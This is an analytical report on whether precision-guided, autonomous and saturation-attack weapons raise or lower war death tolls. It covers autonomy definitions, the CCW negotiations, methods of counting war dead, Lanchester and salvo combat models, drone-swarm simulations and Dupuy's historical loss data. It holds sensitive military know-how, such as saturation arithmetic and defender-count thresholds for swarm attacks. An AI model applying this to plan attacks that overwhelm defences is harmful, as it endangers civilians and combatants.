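# How precision weapons, automated weapons and saturation attacks change the death toll of war

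## Precision, automation, saturation and how war deaths are counted

Over the past half-century, armed forces have gone from firing large numbers of unguided shells and bombs at an area to steering many of their missiles, bombs and drones onto individual targets, with software doing part of the steering and aiming. Sometimes they launch cheap weapons in such numbers that the defender cannot shoot them all down. Researchers disagree about how these changes affect the number of people a major war kills. Some expect fewer deaths, because guided weapons miss less often and machines can do work that used to put soldiers in danger. Others expect more, because an army that can hit whatever it sees will hit far more, and because leaders may find such wars easier to start and harder to finish. They disagree partly because they use the same words in different senses and partly because they rely on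 death counts that measure different things.

### Hitting the aim point and choosing it

A precision weapon is one that its operator or its own guidance system steers to an aim point after launch. Accuracy is how close it lands to that point. Engineers usually state accuracy as the circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the aim point inside which half the weapons fall. Neither "precision" nor "accuracy" covers how the aim point is chosen.

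The size of a weapon's blast affects the death toll separately from its accuracy. A researcher who watched British Reaper drone crews at work, writing in The Conversation, uses "precision" in an unusual sense, to mean only the size and predictability of the blast. The JDAM guidance kit lets an unguided bomb land within 10 to 30 metres of its coordinates, but the 2,000-pound version can kill people several hundred metres away. The Hellfire missile carries about 20 pounds of explosive and has a blast radius of several metres. Since the area under a blast grows with the square of its radius, a warhead that is lethal out to 200 metres covers 400 times the area of one that is lethal out to 10 metres. Accuracy saves bystanders mostly when it lets an air force use smaller or fewer warheads.

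A small, accurate warhead can still kill the wrong people if the target is misidentified. On 29 August 2021, the crew of an American Reaper drone fired a Hellfire missile at a Toyota Corolla in Kabul that they mistook for an Islamic State target's car, killing ten Afghan civilians. Such errors can happen even with good sensors. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, his snipers' scopes and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised fire, and two of his own Rangers were wounded.

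### From guided bombs to autonomous weapons

Most discussion of automated weapons uses terms from the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets", meaning choose and attack them, with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may find its own way to them. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which is a type of autonomous weapon, picks its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. These definitions may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Defining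 Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood 2026) still quoted the 2023 text as the American definition in November.

Familiar weapons fall on the scale roughly as follows.

| Weapon | What a person decides | What the machine does alone | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range drone flown by video link (first-person view, or FPV) | The target and the flight path, up to impact | Keeps itself stable | Remotely piloted |
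| Satellite-guided bomb | The coordinates | Steers to them | Semi-autonomous |
| One-way attack drone, such as the basic Shahed | The coordinates, before launch | Flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on arrival | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that locks on for its last stretch | The target, picked on a screen | Follows the target even if the radio link fails | Semi-autonomous |
| Air defence in automatic mode, such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun | When to switch it on and off | Detects, selects and fires at incoming weapons | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
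| Radar-hunting drone, such as Israel's Harpy | Where and when to launch | Finds and attacks radar emitters | Autonomous |

The last two rows are decades old. Lundgren and Wood point out that the American wording also covers anti-radiation missiles and even landmines, which is one reason they think it is too broad to be much use in argument. The kind of target has changed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, probably the first such deaths, and that similar machines killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

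A weapon's row in the table depends on the orders its operators follow as well as on its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can find, track and attack a target by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack, so in practice it was a semi-autonomous weapon. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 describes it as a drone that a human operator directs, but some analysts think Libyan government forces used it without any link to an operator. An outsider could not tell from the wreckage which way a drone had been used.

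The phrase "specific groups of targets" is also hard to apply. The directive's examples are narrow ones, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flight of aircraft. But a brigade might send a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier and that has since scattered. If the drones hunt for the tanks one by one, Just Security argues, it is unclear whether a person has still selected the targets.

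No definition of lethal autonomous weapons binds states internationally. States have worked on one through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. In September 2026 its group of government experts agreed by consensus on a "characterization" of these weapons, which follows the American wording but adds that the system can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood object that this also covers purely defensive systems, because debris from the missiles these systems destroy can kill people on the ground. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair told delegates that the text depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. That may be a real difference from the American approach, because the text, read literally, would cover an Altius whose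 operator approves every shot. Turkey stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations.

In November the treaty's members met to decide what to do next. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that they opened a path towards an agreement, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate for a binding treaty to American and Russian opposition. Informal terms also vary between sources. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) calls a system with a human "on the loop" semi-autonomous, while Just Security applies the same phrase to the operator-supervised autonomous class.

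Air defences are automated because missiles arrive faster than people can react, and attackers have responded by firing more weapons at once. A salvo is a group of missiles or drones timed to arrive close together. The interception rate is the share of the salvo that the defender's interceptors stop, and the weapons that get through are called leakers. Saturation occurs when a salvo contains more weapons than the defence can engage in the time available, and any weapons beyond that limit are likely to get through. Even below that limit, deaths can rise while the interception rate stays high, because a defence that stops 90 percent of weapons lets through five from a salvo of 50 and 50 from a salvo of 500.

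### Who counts the dead

In military usage, a casualty is a person killed, wounded, missing or captured. News reports often use the word to mean only the dead, so an estimate of 100,000 casualties gets reported as 100,000 deaths. The number of dead in such an estimate depends on the ratio of killed to wounded. Leaving aside the missing and captured, 100,000 casualties would include 25,000 dead if one person was killed for every three wounded, and 50,000 if as many were killed as wounded. A battle death is that of a soldier or civilian killed directly by the fighting. An indirect death results from hunger, disease, cold or lost medical care caused by the war.

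The most solid counts are lists of named dead. Journalists and volunteers build them from obituaries, social media posts and cemetery records, as the Russian outlet Mediazona and the BBC's Russian service have done for Russian soldiers. Anyone can check an entry, and duplicates are easy to remove. These lists give a minimum, because they miss men whose families posted nothing and bodies that nobody recovered, and they can run months behind.

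A verified minimum counts only deaths that meet an official standard of proof. Staff of the UN human rights office in Ukraine record a civilian's death only once they have reasonable grounds to believe the report. The office warns that the true figure is higher, especially in places its staff could not reach, such as Mariupol in 2022. Such a count can rise because more people are being killed or because staff have better access.

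Governments estimate an enemy's losses from intercepted messages, satellite images and prisoners. These estimates are available quickly and include deaths that no family has announced, but they usually combine killed and wounded, and governments seldom publish their methods. A government at war also has an interest in making enemy losses look high and its own look low, which is partly why estimates for Russia and Ukraine remain so far apart.

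Researchers use models to estimate the deaths that nobody recorded. One method uses the overlap between two lists. Suppose one list has 1,000 names, another has 800, and 400 names are on both. The second list includes 40 percent of the names on the first, so if it includes the same share of all deaths, the total is 800 ÷ 0.4 = 2,000. The two lists together have 1,400 names, which leaves an estimated 600 deaths on neither. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. If both lists are more likely to include officers from big cities than conscripts from villages, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Another method, excess mortality, subtracts the deaths that a country would have expected in peacetime from the deaths that occurred. It includes indirect deaths, but its accuracy depends on the peacetime baseline and the wartime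 death records. Where those records have collapsed, researchers interview a sample of households and scale up the answers.

Iraq shows how far death counts can diverge. Between the invasion in March 2003 and mid-2006, the Iraq Body Count project documented fewer than 50,000 civilian deaths from violence. For the same period, the Iraq Family Health Survey, published in 2008, estimated about 151,000 violent deaths, while Burnham and colleagues, in *The Lancet* in 2006, estimated about 601,000. The project's count is lower partly because it included only civilians whose deaths had reached the press or officials, while the surveys also included fighters and unreported deaths. The gap between the two surveys is harder to justify. Burnham's team interviewed about 1,850 households in 47 clusters, and critics argued that its method favoured streets near main roads, where more bombs went off. The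 Iraq Family Health Survey covered over 9,000 households in nearly 1,000 clusters.

Battle deaths alone understate a war's death toll, sometimes by a large factor. The Geneva Declaration Secretariat, in *Global Burden of Armed Violence* (2008), found that indirect deaths in most recent conflicts were three to fifteen times as numerous as direct deaths, and it suggested four indirect deaths for each direct death as a cautious average. Most of those wars took place in poor countries with weak health services, so the ratio may not apply to a war between rich states. But missiles that destroy power stations and hospitals also cause indirect deaths, which a count of people killed by the blast leaves out.

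### Four factors

Weapons can change the toll of war by several routes at once, and a simple product keeps the routes apart:

*expected deaths = chance of war × people exposed × daily risk to each × days of fighting*

The chance of war refers to some fixed period, say the next ten years. The daily risk is an average over everyone exposed, and soldiers and civilians need separate calculations because their risks differ so much. If the risk covers only battle deaths, the result leaves out other deaths. The multiplication also holds only if newcomers replace the dead, though this hardly matters at low risks.

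Suppose two hypothetical countries have a 10 percent chance of war, which would expose 500,000 people to a daily risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for 200 days. The war would kill 500,000 × 1/10,000 × 200 = 10,000 people, so the expected toll is 1,000. If new weapons halved the daily risk to 1 in 20,000, but the war lasted three times as long because neither side could win decisively, it would kill 500,000 × 1/20,000 × 600 = 15,000. Total deaths would rise by half, yet a study that measured only deaths per day would show a large improvement. If leaders also expected war to do less harm, and the chance of war rose from 10 to 15 percent as a result, the expected toll would be 2,250 instead of the original 1,000.

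The factors also affect one another. When fire becomes deadlier, armies spread their soldiers out (dispersion), which lowers the risk to each soldier again. So the deadliness of a weapon's individual shots is a poor guide to its effect on a war's death toll.

Those who think high-technology weapons lower the toll argue mainly that they reduce exposure and daily risk. An air force that can hit a building with one small bomb need not destroy the whole street. A drone or ground robot can go in a soldier's place, and automatic interceptors stop missiles too fast for a human gunner to track. Supporters also argue that software does not panic or take revenge. At a preparatory meeting a week after the experts' report, covered in the transcripts of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate spoke of "big advantages" of autonomous weapons in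 reducing harm, though Russia has an obvious stake in avoiding restrictions. Ramos opposes taking people out of lethal decisions in close ground combat, but accepts that autonomy may work over open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little to confuse a sensor, and that software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009.

Those who think precision and automated weapons raise the death toll largely accept that they can make a single strike less deadly, but argue that other effects outweigh this. Cheap, accurate weapons lead to more strikes, so the risk per day can rise even if the risk per strike falls. Near the front they create a kill zone, a belt on both sides of the line where anyone who moves, including people who come to fetch the wounded, is likely to be seen and attacked. Opponents move into cities and tunnels to escape, as Islamic State did in Mosul,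 which brings the fighting to where civilians live. If neither army can cross the kill zone, the war drags on. A government that expects to lose machines instead of soldiers may also be more willing to start a war.

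## What mathematical models of combat predict

Part of the disagreement is about arithmetic. For more than a century, military officers have used simple equations to estimate losses from the number of shooters, the accuracy of their fire and the strength of the defence. The two most relevant models are Lanchester's equations, which treat a battle as a steady exchange of fire and suit rifles and guns, and the salvo model, which treats it as a few sudden pulses of fire and suits missiles and massed drones. Both models assume that fighting has already begun, so they cover the daily risk and the length of the fighting but not the chance of war.

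### Steady fire

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published his equations during the First World War. J. V. Chase, a US Navy lieutenant, had derived similar equations in 1902, but his paper stayed classified until 1972, according to Wayne Hughes's *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992).

Imagine a Red army of *R* soldiers fighting a Green army of *G*. Every soldier can see the enemy, aims at one man at a time and picks a new target as soon as the old one falls. Each Green soldier puts *g* Red soldiers out of action per day, and each Red soldier puts *r* Green soldiers out of action. The daily losses are then

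*Red's losses per day = gG*

*Green's losses per day = rR*

Red's losses depend on how many Greens are shooting, whatever the size of Red's own army. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other and integrates, which gives a quantity that never changes during the battle:

*rR² − gG² = constant*

If the constant is positive, Green runs out of soldiers first and Red wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, so analysts call this the square law. In MacKay's example, Red has twice as many soldiers and Green's soldiers are three times as effective, but Red still wins because 2² is more than 3.

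With unaimed fire, gunners know only that the enemy is somewhere in an area such as a wood, and they fire into it at random. A shell is more likely to hit someone if more soldiers are there. Red's daily losses become *gGR ÷ S*, where *S* is the area over which Red has spread out. Fighting strength now grows only in proportion to numbers, rather than to their square (the linear law). A Red army that spreads over twice the area halves its daily losses. Spreading out gives no protection against aimed fire as long as the enemy can still see every soldier, so a camera drone over the wood can remove that protection by turning unaimed fire into aimed fire.

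The table below shows a hypothetical battle under the square law. Red starts with 1,000 soldiers and Green with 500, each soldier puts one enemy out of action every 100 days on average, and they fight until Green has nobody left. Losses include the wounded.

| Whose fire becomes twice as accurate | Red's losses | Green's losses | Total | Length in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 134 | 500 | 634 | 55 |
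| Both sides' | 134 | 500 | 634 | 27 |
| Only Green's | 293 | 500 | 793 | 62 |
| Only Red's | 65 | 500 | 565 | 26 |

With the original weapons, Red finishes with √(1,000² − 500²) = 866 soldiers. When both sides double their accuracy, *r* and *g* both double and Red still finishes with 866, because soldiers fall twice as fast but the battle takes half as long. Doubling only the smaller army's accuracy prolongs the battle and raises the total death toll by a quarter, while doubling only the larger army's accuracy shortens the battle and lowers the toll.

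All of this assumes a fight to the finish. If a ceasefire stopped the same battle after 20 days, the total would be 272 with the original weapons and 495 if both sides were twice as accurate. If both governments replaced every soldier they lost, losses would stay at 15 a day with the original weapons and 30 a day with the more accurate ones. In Lanchester's model, then, greater accuracy on both sides does not raise the toll if the armies fight until one collapses, but it does if diplomacy or a lack of money ends the war first.

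If both armies use unaimed fire and are spread over equal areas, Red would lose about 500 soldiers in destroying Green, for a total loss of about 1,000 on both sides. Landing shells closer to the aim point would change little, because the gunners have no particular soldier to aim at. More shells or bigger bursts would speed up the battle, but if both sides had them, the total would again be the same.

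MacKay also considers a small force with far better weapons than its much larger enemy. At first the small force has so many targets that it finds them easily, while the large army cannot use its numerical advantage. The small force can then win at least the early stages of a battle that it would lose under the square law, inflicting far heavier losses than it suffers. Its rate of killing falls as targets run out.

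### Pulses of missiles

Hughes thought steady fire was the wrong picture for missiles, which arrive together and can disable a ship before it fires back. His salvo model appeared in a book in 1986, and Steven Wills (2022) of the Center for Maritime Strategy describes it as a standard method of understanding cruise-missile combat. If *A* attacking units fire one salvo at *B* defending units, then

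*units that B loses = (αA − zB) ÷ w*

Here α is the number of accurate shots from each attacker, *z* is the number that each defender can stop, and *w* is the number of hits that put one defender out of action. Hughes assumes that the defence stops every accurate shot up to a total of *zB* and none beyond it, so nothing gets through if *zB* is at least α*A*.

Suppose ten ships each launch five accurate missiles at five other ships. Each defender can shoot down ten missiles, and two hits put a ship out of action. The defenders can stop all 50 missiles, so no ship is hit. If better guidance raises the number of accurate missiles per attacker by 20 percent, from five to six, ten get through and all five ships are put out of action. Accuracy and volume are interchangeable in this model because only their product, α*A*, enters the equation, so twelve attackers with the old missiles would do the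 same damage.

Pulses can also cause the winner more losses than steady fire would. Hughes calculates that in 1942 the aircraft of one American or Japanese carrier could, on average, put one enemy carrier out of action. If three carriers met two under steady fire, the three would win and lose about three quarters of one carrier's strength. If both sides launched their aircraft simultaneously, the winner would lose two carriers. The larger side would lose none if it struck first, and would have one left if the smaller side struck first. Hughes calls such situations unstable and finds that the instability grows as weapons become more powerful relative to the number of hits a ship can survive. This may be the only point at which the model bears on the chance of war, since a government that expects to lose most of its fleet to a surprise salvo has a reason to shoot first. Hughes notes that his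 measure resembles those in models of nuclear exchange.

### Saturation

Interceptors sometimes miss, so some weapons get through even when the defence has time to fire at all of them. A defence with time for 90 attempts, each with a 90 percent chance of success, destroys 81 weapons on average in an attack of 100. The other 19 get through, nine because the interceptors missed and ten because the defence had no time to fire at them. Against 200 weapons it still destroys 81, so 119 get through. Doubling the attack therefore increases the number that get through about sixfold.

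| Weapons in the salvo | Leakers if the defence can make only 90 attempts | Its interception rate | Leakers if a defence always stops 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 90% | 5 |
| 90 | 9 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 | 19 | 81% | 10 |
| 200 | 119 | 40.5% | 20 |

A defence that stops a constant share of incoming missiles has no saturation point, so doubling the attack only doubles the leakers. Hughes models decoys and evasive manoeuvres this way because one decoy can confuse many missiles at once, whereas each interceptor can be used only once. Many defences combine these measures with interceptors. If decoys drew off half of the leakers in the example, about 10 would remain from the salvo of 100 and about 60 from the salvo of 200, still a sixfold rise.

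Better interceptors help little once the defence is saturated. If each attempt succeeded 99 percent of the time, the number of weapons getting through would fall only from 119 to 111 out of 200. If the defence could make 180 attempts at the old success rate, only 38 would get through. Automating air defence helps mainly by raising the number of attempts.

A missile defence can also be saturated locally. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) examines small orbiting interceptors that could each reach only a patch of sky 150 kilometres in radius. Full coverage without gaps would take about 14,000 interceptors, seven times the 2,000 proposed. Even then, over most of the covered area, the system could engage only one missile at a time from the same launch site, so two fired together would saturate it.

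*A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* adds chance to Hughes's equation and finds that the average number of surviving ships barely changes, but that this average can be a very poor guide to the likely outcome. Michael Armstrong of Brock University in Canada compared the version with chance against random simulations of 486 scenarios. It did well in general, but less well when the missiles' successes and failures were linked, as they would be if one broken radar spoiled every shot. Linked outcomes matter because they can make a bad day much worse without changing the average. Suppose a city's defence makes 90 attempts to stop 100 weapons, and the attempts all succeed on nine days out of ten and all fail on the tenth. An average of 19 weapons get through, as in the example above, but the city is hit by 10 on a good day and 100 on a bad one.

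Whether real defences have a sharp threshold is an empirical matter, which the interception rates measured in recent missile and drone attacks can test.

### Simulated drone swarms

When drones defend against drones, the defenders can be shot down too, and both sides are moving. One-line equations are no longer enough, so researchers simulate each drone separately. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) still uses a simple threshold, treating the defenders as saturated whenever the surviving attackers equal or outnumber them. Two other papers from 2026, by overlapping teams centred on the US Naval Postgraduate School, measure where the threshold lies.

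*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) simulates 50 drones attacking a valuable target defended by 1 to 70 drones. Drones on both sides can destroy each other, more easily at close range. The attackers also veer away from defenders, so defenders can herd them as well as shoot at them. For each number of defenders, a computer searches for the defenders' flight paths that give the target the best chance of surviving. As defenders are added, the probability that the target is destroyed falls steeply from almost 1 to almost 0. The critical defender count is the smallest number of defenders that brings this probability to about 0.

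The count depended heavily on one modelling assumption about how much a defender that has probably been shot down still influences the attackers' flight.

| Influence of a defender that is probably lost | Critical count if attackers' weapons reach 10% farther | Critical count if defenders' weapons reach 10% farther |
|---|---|---|
| It repels attackers as strongly as before | 21 | 21 |
| Its effect shrinks with its chance of survival | 52 | 37 |
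| Its effect stops once that chance falls to half | 65 | 30 |

The figure of 21 is an error that Walton and colleagues set out to expose. In that version of the model, destroyed defenders went on deterring attackers, so the computer learned to station defenders where they would soon be destroyed. When Walton and colleagues replayed the fights 200 times with random losses, removing each destroyed drone, the two other versions matched the outcomes fairly well and this one did not. But those two still differ by 13 defenders in one case and seven in the other, in opposite directions. The credible estimates for stopping the same 50 attackers run from 30 to 65, and the change in weapon range accounts for much of the spread. Walton and colleagues say that nobody should read the counts as requirements for a real engagement, because they have not calibrated the model against one.

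*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulates drones that defend a target by flying at the centre of the attacking swarm. In one run, 40 defenders met 40 attackers with identical weapons. The attackers flew around the defenders, which had to give chase, and the defence lost every drone as well as the target. The team then varied numbers, rates of fire and weapon ranges over many runs. In each setting, the share of attackers that survived dropped from nearly all to nearly none as the number of defenders grew. The drop came at a value the team calls the effective number of attackers, and they put the minimum for a successful defence at about twice that number. When the two sides' weapons have equal range and rate of fire, the fitted formula gives 50 attackers an effective number of about 41, so the defence needs about 83 drones.

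In these results, the number of attackers matters more than their rate of fire. Doubling the number of attackers doubles the number of defenders needed, but doubling the attackers' rate of fire multiplies it by only about 1.5, because the requirement grows as the rate of fire to the power of 0.6. That power is closer to the square law's 0.5 than to the linear law's 1, so the simulated swarms behave much as Lanchester's law for aimed fire would suggest, even though nobody built that law into them. Below a certain weapon range, defenders become so ineffective that the attacking swarm is in effect 10 to 100 times larger. Clark and colleagues suspect that this drop is related to the distance at which attackers swerve away, which the team kept fixed. As with the other team's work, nobody has checked the flight and weapon rules against real drones.

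The estimate of 83 is higher than any figure in the table, partly because Clark's defenders follow a crude rule while Walton's fly optimised paths. It is hard to say which is closer to a real defence. Neither simulation includes people, so neither can be used to estimate how many would die if the target were a power station or a barracks.

### How the models fare against real battles

Lanchester's equations have been tested more rigorously, because historians have assembled day-by-day records of the battle of Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) tried the square law, the linear law and a logarithmic law, in which an army's losses depend only on its own size. None fitted well, and none was consistently better than the others. An earlier paper, *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*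 (1998), included data on air sorties and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) gives figures for how poorly the laws fit real battles. In the Lucas and Turkes study, each law explained only about 10 percent of the daily variation in losses at Kursk and at best about 30 percent in the Ardennes. An analysis that counted only the troops actually fighting did better at Kursk, with 62 percent for the linear law and 29 percent for the square law. Splitting the battle into phases, such as attack and withdrawal, raised the figure to around 80 percent for all the laws. But using the average losses in each phase did just as well, so the equations added nothing.

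Pincombe and colleagues also found that Soviet losses at Kursk closely followed the tonnage of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, with a correlation of 0.89. From the fourth day of the battle to the fourteenth, however, that tonnage had no relation to the number of German soldiers. This suggests that Lanchester was wrong to use the number of soldiers as a stand-in for the amount of fire. The evidence covers only two weeks of one battle, but it suggests that a model of a drone war should give the number of drones and shells priority over the number of troops.

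Even a combat law that fitted the data would give only the probabilities of different outcomes. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (Liang and Zhong, 2025) adds random events to the square law. In one of its cases, 60 attackers face 20 defenders who are nine times as effective. At one moment in the battle, the equations without random events give exactly 33 surviving attackers and 11 surviving defenders, while the version with them gives a broad range of results around those numbers.

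Analysts still apply Lanchester's equations to current wars. In *Is Ukraine-Russia War Entering the End Game?*, the social scientist Peter Turchin applied a model of this type in the war's fifth year and forecast that Ukraine's defeat was inevitable "barring a Black Swan event". That is much too confident, given how such equations did on Kursk with far better data. In *Analyzing Russia–Ukraine War Patterns Based on Lanchester Model Using SINDy Algorithm*, Chung and Jeong (2024) fitted their version to losses of armoured vehicles because information on the two armies' combat power was limited. Vehicle losses are easier to verify than deaths, but they are a poor measure of losses among soldiers on foot.

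There is less evidence for the salvo model. Hughes describes a student's thesis that checked simple naval equations, for steady fire and for salvos, against 14 battles of the two world wars. The equations reproduced the battles fairly well when the student supplied facts from each battle, such as who fired, when, and how often they hit. Hughes concedes that without those facts no model, however complex, could have predicted the results. Another student compared the missile version with 275 simulated battles and found two main departures from the equation: missiles bunched on some targets and missed others, and the larger side wasted shots on ships already out of action. When Hughes wrote, no two fleets had fought a large missile battle that could settle how well the model works.

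He also counted ships out of action, not sailors killed. Sinking a ship takes roughly two to four times as many hits as disabling it, so one ship out of action could mean a few deaths or the loss of the whole crew. Deaths vary even more on land. The 119 leakers in the saturation example could kill hundreds of people in crowded apartment blocks, or very few if warnings had sent everyone to shelters, which neither family of models includes. A sixfold rise in leakers causes a sixfold rise in deaths only if each leaker kills as many people as before.

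The models also hold tactics fixed while the fighting goes on. *Beyond the Battlefield* describes a simulation of the Russia–Ukraine war in which attackers and defenders learn, and the side that adapts faster in protecting and repairing its infrastructure gains the long-term advantage. The simulation is meant for exploring how such a war works, not for forecasting. On the battlefield, the adaptation that most affects the death toll is probably dispersion. Armies have practised it for centuries, but Lanchester's equations treat it as fixed or ignore it.

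## Four centuries of battle records

Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel who spent decades compiling battle statistics, found that as armies adapted to new weapons, the share of an army lost per day of battle fell from the seventeenth century to the twentieth, even though the theoretical killing power of weapons grew many thousandfold. If that pattern still holds, deadlier weapons need not increase the daily loss rate at the front. However, wars did not get smaller over the same period.

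### Scoring weapons

Dupuy explained his lethality index in the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army. For a weapon without its own vehicle, the index is a product of six numbers:

*index = strikes per hour × people hit per strike × chance that a hit disables × range factor × accuracy × reliability*

The range factor is 1 plus the square root of the effective range in thousands of yards. A sword makes 100 strokes an hour, one in five of them disabling, and every other factor is 1, so it scores 20. A 105 mm howitzer fires 100 shells an hour over 12,000 yards, and Dupuy credited each shell with 1,690 victims, which gives 100 × 1,690 × 1 × 4.46 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 644,000. For tanks and aircraft, he added up the scores of the weapons on board, multiplied the sum by the square root of the speed in miles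 per hour, and added an allowance for the vehicle's ability to survive hits.

| Weapon | Lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Eighteenth-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| Mid-nineteenth-century rifle | 154 |
| Magazine rifle of 1903 | 778 |
| First World War machine gun | about 12,700 |
| 105 mm howitzer | 644,000 |
| Second World War medium tank | 2,203,000 |
| Second World War fighter-bomber | 3,037,900 |

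Most of the howitzer's score comes from the figure of 1,690 victims per shell. Dupuy assumed that one target stood on every four square feet, so he divided the area of the burst by four. No army stood that close together under artillery fire in 1944. The index therefore measures what a weapon could do in an hour to a crowd that never thins out or takes cover. Dupuy also admitted that he had chosen some of the inputs arbitrarily, including the constant in the range factor.

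The same study estimated how many casualties weapons caused in practice. A 12-pounder cannon in the Napoleonic Wars, with an index of 3,970, caused about 24 casualties per battle. An artillery piece in the heaviest fighting in Normandy caused about 20 a day, although the howitzer's index is 160 times the cannon's. Both estimates are rough because nobody recorded which weapon hit whom. Dupuy assumed that cannon caused 35 percent of Napoleonic casualties, and the Normandy figure divides American losses by the number of guns in a typical American corps, as if both sides had the same artillery. But even if one of the estimates is wrong by a factor of five, casualties per gun did not rise nearly as much as the index.

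### Losses per day

In his master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, Yigit (2000) analysed an army database of 660 battles fought between 1600 and 1982. The table gives his averages for seven wars. He had no data on the depth of the battlefield before 1805, so the figures for space per soldier begin with the Napoleonic Wars.

| War | Attackers' daily casualties | Defenders' daily casualties | Square metres per attacker | Square metres per defender |
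|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years' War | 20.1% | 24.2% | – | – |
| Napoleonic Wars | 13.6% | 16.2% | 222 | 309 |
| American Civil War | 8.9% | 13.5% | 296 | 352 |
| Franco-Prussian War | 7.1% | 18.4% | 470 | 708 |
| First World War | 5.0% | 11.4% | 2,900 | 5,400 |
| Second World War | 1.8% | 6.3% | 13,800 | 32,400 |
| Arab-Israeli War of 1973 | 1.3% | 2.2% | 28,500 | 33,400 |

Yigit describes these losses as deaths, but they must include the wounded. In his data, Napoleonic attackers lost 17 percent of their troops per battle and defenders lost 22 percent. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization gives similar figures for killed and wounded together in those wars, 15 percent for winners and 20 percent for losers.

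Yigit, following Dupuy, identifies two periods in which the decline reversed and daily losses rose. The first came under Napoleon, when his enemies learned his methods and the quality of the troops fell, so both sides relied on mass attacks. The second came by the 1860s, when armies had adopted rifles that fired a conical bullet accurately at several times the range of the old musket. Attackers' daily losses rose from 8.0 percent in the US–Mexican War of the 1840s to 8.9 percent in the American Civil War, and defenders' losses rose again in the Franco-Prussian War. This second period is the closest historical parallel to the arrival of precision weapons, and for a time the more accurate weapon made battle more dangerous.

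Christopher Lawrence, who now directs the Dupuy Institute, disputes part of the trend. In *The Effects of Dispersion on Combat* (1996), he used a related set of 605 engagements and found that daily losses stayed roughly level from 1600 to the early 1800s, then fell steadily and settled at a much lower level from the Second World War on. On this reading, the fall took about a century and a half and may have ended before precision weapons became common. The institute's *Attrition In Future Land Combat* notes that Dupuy found losses in 1973 to be roughly the same as in the Second World War, and that nobody had established whether they had fallen further since.

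Army-wide averages also understate the danger at the front. Large formations lose a smaller share of their people than small ones, partly because many of their members drive, cook or repair things far from the enemy. According to the Dupuy Institute, a division in western Europe in the Second World War lost 1 to 3 percent a day on average, but the typical rate was 8 percent for a battalion and 21 percent for a company. Heavily engaged American units in Normandy lost about 18 percent a day for short periods, as much as a Napoleonic army. So part of the long decline in loss rates comes from the growth of armies behind the front line rather than from less danger to the soldiers who fought.

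### Why losses per day fell

The simplest explanation is that soldiers spread out. The howitzer shell's burst covers 6,750 square feet (about 630 square metres), enough to hit 1,690 people in Dupuy's imaginary crowd. It would hit about three attackers if they were spread evenly at Napoleonic density. At the density of attackers in the Second World War, only one in 22 randomly placed shells would have anyone within its burst.

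Armies can spread out only so far, because their reserves must be able to reach any point where the enemy breaks through. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization suggested that reserves should be able to reach any part of the sector within about four hours. A Napoleonic army of 100,000 could cross its own sector on foot in three hours. By the First World War, a force that size covered 140 square miles, and reserves on foot needed eight and a half hours. In the Second World War it covered 1,727 square miles, but trucks cut the crossing time to about four hours.

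The study also added up the lethality indices of all the weapons in each force and compared the total with the area the force covered. In the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War, the area in square miles was larger than the total index in millions (8 against 5.5, and 1,727 against 1,280). In the American Civil War and the First World War it was smaller (10 against 14, and 140 against 233). Dupuy took this to mean that armies in those two wars had not yet adapted to their weapons. If he was right, soldiers are in most danger after a new weapon arrives and before armies adapt to it, but four wars are very little evidence, and the totals contain all the guesswork of the index.

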